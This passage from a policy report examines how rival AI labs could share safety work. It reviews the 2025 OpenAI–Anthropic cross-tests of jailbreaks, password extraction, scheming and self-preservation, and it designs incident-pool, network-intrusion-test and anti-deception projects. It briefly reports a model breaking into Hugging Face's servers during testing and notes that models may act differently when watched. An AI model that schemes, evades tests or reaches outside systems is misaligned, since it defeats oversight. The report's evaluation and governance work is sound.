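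Independent reviewers with full access and the right to publish their conclusions can replace some of this lost scrutiny. They cost money, and few people have the right expertise and no ties to a lab. They also can't fully replace hundreds of outside scientists, any of whom might notice a problem the reviewers missed.

The cryptography group urged labs to share which systems had resisted attack and how much effort the labs had spent on each, as well as what they had broken. A consortium could usually publish similar information about failed attacks. These are good evidence that a safeguard works, and although attackers can learn from them where not to look, publishing them is less dangerous than publishing successful ones.

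Small developers lose the most from secrecy. Those that build on downloaded models may share a large lab's weaknesses and be the last to hear about them. The FMF's planned pilot starts with other frontier labs, so most startups would still have to wait. Keeping results from rivals can also lead to antitrust complaints. A consortium should therefore give fixes to non-members even when it can't explain the flaw, and pay someone to help them install the fixes.

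Secrecy does help the members in one way, by making free-riding harder. In the deception test example, joining left the lab only $1 million better off, since the venture would publish the test anyway. If only members could use the test, the lab could expect nothing as an outsider instead of $20 million, so it would have a strong reason to join even if it expected leaks to cost it $5 million rather than $1 million. This assumes that customers would trust a test they couldn't inspect. Secrecy also gives members a selfish reason to call their work dangerous.

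### How much research needs any of this

Many researchers would object that most safety work carries little hazard and that labs should publish it, and they are largely right. Neither a method for training models to admit uncertainty nor a study of why models flatter their users helps anyone build a weapon. A consortium may have to keep a test's questions secret until labs have run it, so that developers can't train models on the answers, but it can publish them afterwards.

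Much can be published even in sensitive fields. The FMF's *Publications* page lists open papers on thresholds for biological risk, types of biological safety test, and security practices for AI agents. These papers explain how to think about the risks but omit details that would help someone cause them.

However, the exceptions matter more for a consortium than their number suggests. Commercially, tests of hacking ability, collections of jailbreaks and detailed incident reports are among the easiest things for rivals to share, but they are also among the most dangerous to publish. An ordinary research grant may be enough to produce results that labs can safely publish. When a result is too dangerous to publish, a private channel may be the only way for one lab's discovery to protect another's users.

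The consortium's rules should make publication the default. A member that wants to withhold a result would have to explain in writing who could misuse it and how, and a reviewer with no stake in the lab would decide. Each decision to withhold should expire, perhaps after six months, unless the reviewer renews it. Otherwise members will keep old findings secret just because nobody has got round to releasing them. The reviewer will sometimes be wrong, but wrongly withholding a paper is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it, because the consortium can't take back a published paper. That justifies withholding a finding in a close case about weapons or attacks on critical systems, but not in a case where the worst result is embarrassment for the lab.

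## Testing three joint AI safety projects against the drug model

Rival AI labs have already tried some joint safety work without anything like a drug safety consortium. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and a year later they and Google began planning a more permanent arrangement.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2025

Each company ran its own internal safety tests on models that the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the interface that Anthropic's customers use. It compared them with two of its own models that answer directly, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two of its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing first. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests.

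| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Hide a password in the model's instructions, then try to extract it | Both Claude models and o3 had perfect scores |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguises | The reasoning models and both Claude models did well, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 less so |
| Admitting ignorance | Factual questions with no web access | The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 got more right and more wrong |
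| Scheming | 13 scenarios that reward breaking a rule or lying about it, with 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, with almost no difference between the companies |

The results on factual questions are hard to turn into a ranking. On one of the two tests, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models, so they differed mainly in how willing they were to guess. Counting false statements would favour Claude and counting correct answers would favour o3, so a consortium would have to choose between these measures before it could say which model was safer.

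Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The o3 model was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks, though reasoning didn't stop o4-mini from helping with misuse.

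OpenAI's automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models on jailbreaks, but when staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. The grader scored blunt refusals correctly but sometimes marked more tactful ones as failures, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. A test that one lab developed on its own models can therefore be unfair to another lab's, which is a good reason for rivals to check a shared test before anyone relies on it.

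OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions. It had designed almost all the scheming scenarios to catch its own smaller models, and it knew those models much better than it knew Claude. The results also dated quickly, since OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before it published them.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools that same month, alleging that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The companies still published their findings, but a standing consortium shouldn't rely on goodwill. Its contract should guarantee access for safety testing even when members are in a dispute.

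OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run and thought more standard tools would make the next round even easier. Anthropic later released one such tool, Petri, in which AI agents create test environments for other models. Petri is open source, so a lab can use it without joining a consortium.

### What came of the September 2026 talks

The talks OpenAI disclosed on 15 September 2026 were about a more permanent arrangement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies were exploring a self-regulator like the one that oversees US brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-led body of that kind on 14 July, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The companies were discussing one before Dario Amodei called in September for labs to coordinate on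 testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

The only known result so far is a plan for the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

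The most detailed account of SAFA is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, and decide who is qualified to conduct audits. The planners hadn't settled whether SAFA would run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI. They didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would shut out competitors.

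The labs originally wanted the government to take part. That plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

SAFA is modeled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, but without the government it would lack much of what makes FINRA work. US law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. SAFA's enforcement powers are still unknown, as Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited airlines as a precedent for cooperation on safety, but airlines also have a strong regulator.

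Labs can evidently run a one-off exercise and agree on an agenda without a consortium. But the 2025 results didn't require either lab to change a model, and nobody yet knows whether SAFA's results would. Competing labs have also limited their joint work to projects that reveal little about how they build their products.

### Six questions for three projects

The three projects below are hypothetical, and the figures in their designs are illustrative. The first would pool records of incidents and near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't), much like eTOX, the database of old animal studies. The second is a shared test of whether a model can break into computer networks, which resembles PSTC's kidney tests. The third is a method for training safer models that rival labs would develop together. Neither drug project did anything like it.

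| Question | Incident and near-miss pool | Shared network intrusion test | Joint training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requires the result? | Governments, for serious incidents only | Nobody yet, though auditors or EU standards bodies could | Nobody, because regulators ask for evidence of safety and not for one method |
| Will the necessary rivals join? | Probably, but they may hold back their worst records | Probably, since two labs can build it and the others only have to take it | Unlikely, because each would give away part of its product |
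| Does the law allow it? | Yes, if the records leave out prices and launch plans | Yes, if each lab decides by itself what to release | Probably, but with the most legal risk |
| How much capability does it give away? | Little, if the host removes details of how labs build models | Little, if the host keeps its methods for getting a model's best performance | A lot |
| Does it last? | Yes, because new records replace old ones | Only if the host renews it every few months | Uncertain, because new models may need new methods |
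| Can the members publish it? | Summaries at once, details after fixes | Scores at once, networks after they retire them | Mostly |
| Verdict | Start now, on a small scale | Start once someone promises in writing to use it | Fund outside research instead |

### A pool of incident and near-miss records

Labs already have many of these records, just as the eTOX companies already had their old studies, so starting a pool would take little extra work. One lab's accident can also be a warning to the others. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing, every lab that tests its models' hacking abilities had a reason to check whether those models could reach outside systems.

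Pooling helps most with failures that each lab rarely sees. Suppose investigators need ten cases to recognise a pattern, and each lab sees two a year. One lab would need five years, while five labs that shared every case would need one. If the five labs shared only 40 percent of their cases, they would need two and a half years, and would probably have replaced the models involved by then.

California and the EU already require labs to report serious incidents, though not ordinary near misses. California still has to decide some of how it will implement its law, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) predicts that these choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state. If California accepted the pool's form for its own reports, labs would have less paperwork, and other governments might adopt the form too. The pool shouldn't pass records to regulators automatically, because members would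 then share less.

| Feature | Illustrative design |
|---|---|
| Members | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, starting when any three have signed |
| Host | A non-profit used to holding rivals' secrets, such as MITRE, which runs the airlines' data programme |
| Funding | $5 million a year: $800,000 from each of five labs, and $1 million from a foundation to help small developers install fixes |
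| Data rules | Every record states what the model did, what it had permission to do, how serious the result was and how the lab found out. The host can hide the lab's name, the prompts and the model version |
| Schedule | 20 old records from each lab within two months, then serious incidents within a week and near misses monthly |
| Stopping rule | Close after a year unless three labs can each name a safeguard they changed because of another lab's record |

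The FMF could run the pool instead, but SpaceXAI isn't a member.

The pool shouldn't let labs keep serious incidents entirely private, an option eTOX gave companies for their data, because labs would use it for the records that matter most. A lab that worries about revealing its methods could give the sensitive details to the host, who would tell the other members only what they needed to check their own systems.

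Someone also has to look for missing records. The auditor that each lab is due to hire under the White House accord could pick 30 eligible incidents at random from the lab's internal files and check whether they are in the pool. If the lab had withheld one record in ten, the chance of finding at least one missing would be

$$1 - (0.9)^{30} \approx 96\%$$

This check wouldn't catch incidents that staff never wrote down, and managers might discourage them from doing so once the pool exists. The auditor should therefore also ask engineers, in confidence, what has gone wrong recently.

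### A shared test that regulators accept

The second project would build the network intrusion test drafted earlier and renew it every quarter, once a regulator, auditor or large buyer has committed in writing to using it. SAFA could eventually make that commitment, but for now the auditors hired under the White House accord are better candidates.

The draft test issues a warning after any confirmed break-in. This warning may no longer be very informative for the best models. GPT-6 Astra would probably break into at least one network out of 300, given its perfect score on ExploitBench. The host should therefore build networks at several levels of difficulty and report a success rate for each.

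Splitting the 300 networks evenly across three levels makes the results less precise. If a model fails every attempt at a level with 100 networks, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate there is below about 3 percent. If all 300 networks were at that level, the limit would be about 1 percent.

The written commitment should also specify what the lab must do after a warning. If the model stays on the lab's own computers, the lab might have to show that its safeguards stop such attacks. If the lab plans to release the model's weights, the model's raw ability matters much more, because users will be able to remove the safeguards. A shared test could be most useful for deciding whether to release the weights.

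| Feature | Illustrative design |
|---|---|
| Members | Two labs that help to build the test, and at least two more that agree to take it |
| Host | An independent testing organisation with secure premises, with CAISI advising as the FDA advised PSTC |
| Funding | $10 million a year, half from the labs and half from a government or foundation |
| Data rules | The host keeps current networks secret and publishes every model's scores. It publishes old networks once software makers have fixed the flaws |
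| Schedule | Three months to obtain a written commitment, three to build the test and one for a second team to repeat it, then new networks every quarter |
| Stopping rule | Don't build it without a written commitment. Close it if two versions in a row can't tell strong models from weak ones, or if nobody uses a result in a decision for a year |

The budget assumes that each network costs $5,000 to build, so 300 networks cost $1.5 million a quarter. Testing ten models, including some old ones for comparison, takes 3,000 attempts at $200 each, which adds $600,000. Staff and security add $400,000, for a total of $2.5 million a quarter. A government or foundation should pay a large share so that the host doesn't depend entirely on the companies it tests.

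OpenAI's grading errors in 2025 suggest two more rules. People from each founding lab should read a random sample of the results for the other lab's models. Any lab should also be able to challenge its score, and someone who works for neither the host nor a member should decide the dispute.

Members may want to add a test for deception, since deception worries many safety researchers most. They should develop it separately and call its results provisional, because a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. If both tests counted towards the same approval, doubts about the deception test could delay the more reliable one.

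### A jointly developed training method

In the third project, rival labs would jointly develop a method for training models not to deceive people. Customers would pay for a more honest model, so each lab has a reason to keep such a method private.

Suppose a successful method would be worth $60 million to a lab. A joint project has a 50 percent chance of success, so the lab can expect $30 million from it. But the lab must spend $5 million on staff and computing and reveal a method it already uses, losing an advantage worth $24 million. That leaves an expected gain of $1 million. If the lab works alone, it has only a 30 percent chance of success, so it can expect $18 million, or $13 million after spending the same $5 million. The lab would therefore do better alone, even though the joint project is more likely to succeed.

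A regulator could change this by requiring a level of honesty that no lab could reach alone, but no such requirement exists. An honest broker can't hide the method from members who need to use it. The antitrust risk is also higher than for the other two projects.

A foundation could support a smaller project that does without most of the labs' private knowledge. Outside researchers would develop the method on models whose weights are public, and labs would try the finished version on their own models.

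A joint project could measure progress with existing public tests, such as MASK for deception and HarmBench for jailbreaks. Anthropic has studied whether AI agents can act as automated researchers and train models to be less deceptive, less flattering and harder to jailbreak. It chose these problems partly because many of them already have public tests, and partly because a shortage of researchers' time still slows the work. AI agents might therefore let a small outside team try many more ideas than it could by hand.

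| Feature | Illustrative design |
|---|---|
| Members | Two university or non-profit teams that do the research, and two labs that try out the method |
| Host | A university that doesn't depend on either lab for funding |
| Funding | $6 million for one year from a foundation, plus computing power from the labs |
| Data rules | The researchers publish their work on open models after checking for dangerous details. The labs say only whether the method made their own models less deceptive, and whether it made them less able |
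| Schedule | Three months to measure existing models, six to develop the method and three for the second team to repeat the results |
| Stopping rule | End after nine months if the method hasn't cut deception by a quarter on a hidden test |

The hidden test is necessary because researchers can train a model to do well on a public test without making it more honest elsewhere. To apply the stopping rule, the team would compare the specially trained model with a copy trained in the usual way.

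The test also needs enough questions to detect the method's effect. If the ordinary copy deceives people in 20 percent of cases and the special copy in 15 percent, the method has cut deception by a quarter. With 1,000 independent questions for each model, the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 3 points. With 200 questions it would be about 7 points, and the team couldn't tell whether the method worked.

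The same comparison would measure capability spillover. Before the work starts, the foundation should decide how large an increase in capability it would accept.

A serious weakness of this version is that methods that work on an open model may fail on a more capable one, and the outside team won't know what else the labs do in training. Labs publish little about which parts of their training make their models behave well. Even general information, such as which stage of training reduces deception most, would help the team decide what to try, and would reveal much less than the full training method.

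### Early signs of failure

Some of the stopping rules take a year to apply, but a funder can often spot trouble sooner.

An incident pool may fill up with harmless records. To check for this, the host can compare each lab's contributions with the auditor's sample of its internal files. If 20% of the incidents in the sample are serious but only 2% of the lab's records in the pool are, the lab is probably choosing what to share. The host should then ask for the missing serious records before asking for more records in general. Counting records won't reveal the problem, and comparing labs with each other can mislead, because a lab with few serious incidents may just be more careful.

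A test that runs on schedule is still useless if nobody acts on the results. Every quarter, the funder should ask members to name a release, safeguard or contract that a result changed. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which led OpenAI to change the model, is a good standard. If labs mention the test in their publicity but can't name a decision it affected, the funder should go back to the regulator or buyer that promised to use it.

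Lawyers may also narrow the agenda one topic at a time, with a sensible reason for each cut. The members should keep a copy of the original agenda and record what the lawyers removed and why. Removing prices and launch dates does no harm. But if lawyers remove all unreleased models from the test, or all recent incidents from the pool, the remaining work may not need a consortium. Testing only released models was reasonable for the 2025 pilot, but it would be disappointing if a permanent project still had that limit after two years.

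If policy staff start attending in place of engineers, that is another warning sign. The members may be getting good publicity from the project but little technical help.

Finally, setting up an organisation can become a substitute for doing the work. One person who had worked with the FMF said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new body, according to 李. SAFA's planners were considering well-known people for chief executive, including former US secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, while still debating whether SAFA would test any models. That may be a normal way to start an organisation, but a funder can insist on earlier results by withholding most of the money until members have exchanged real records or run a first test.
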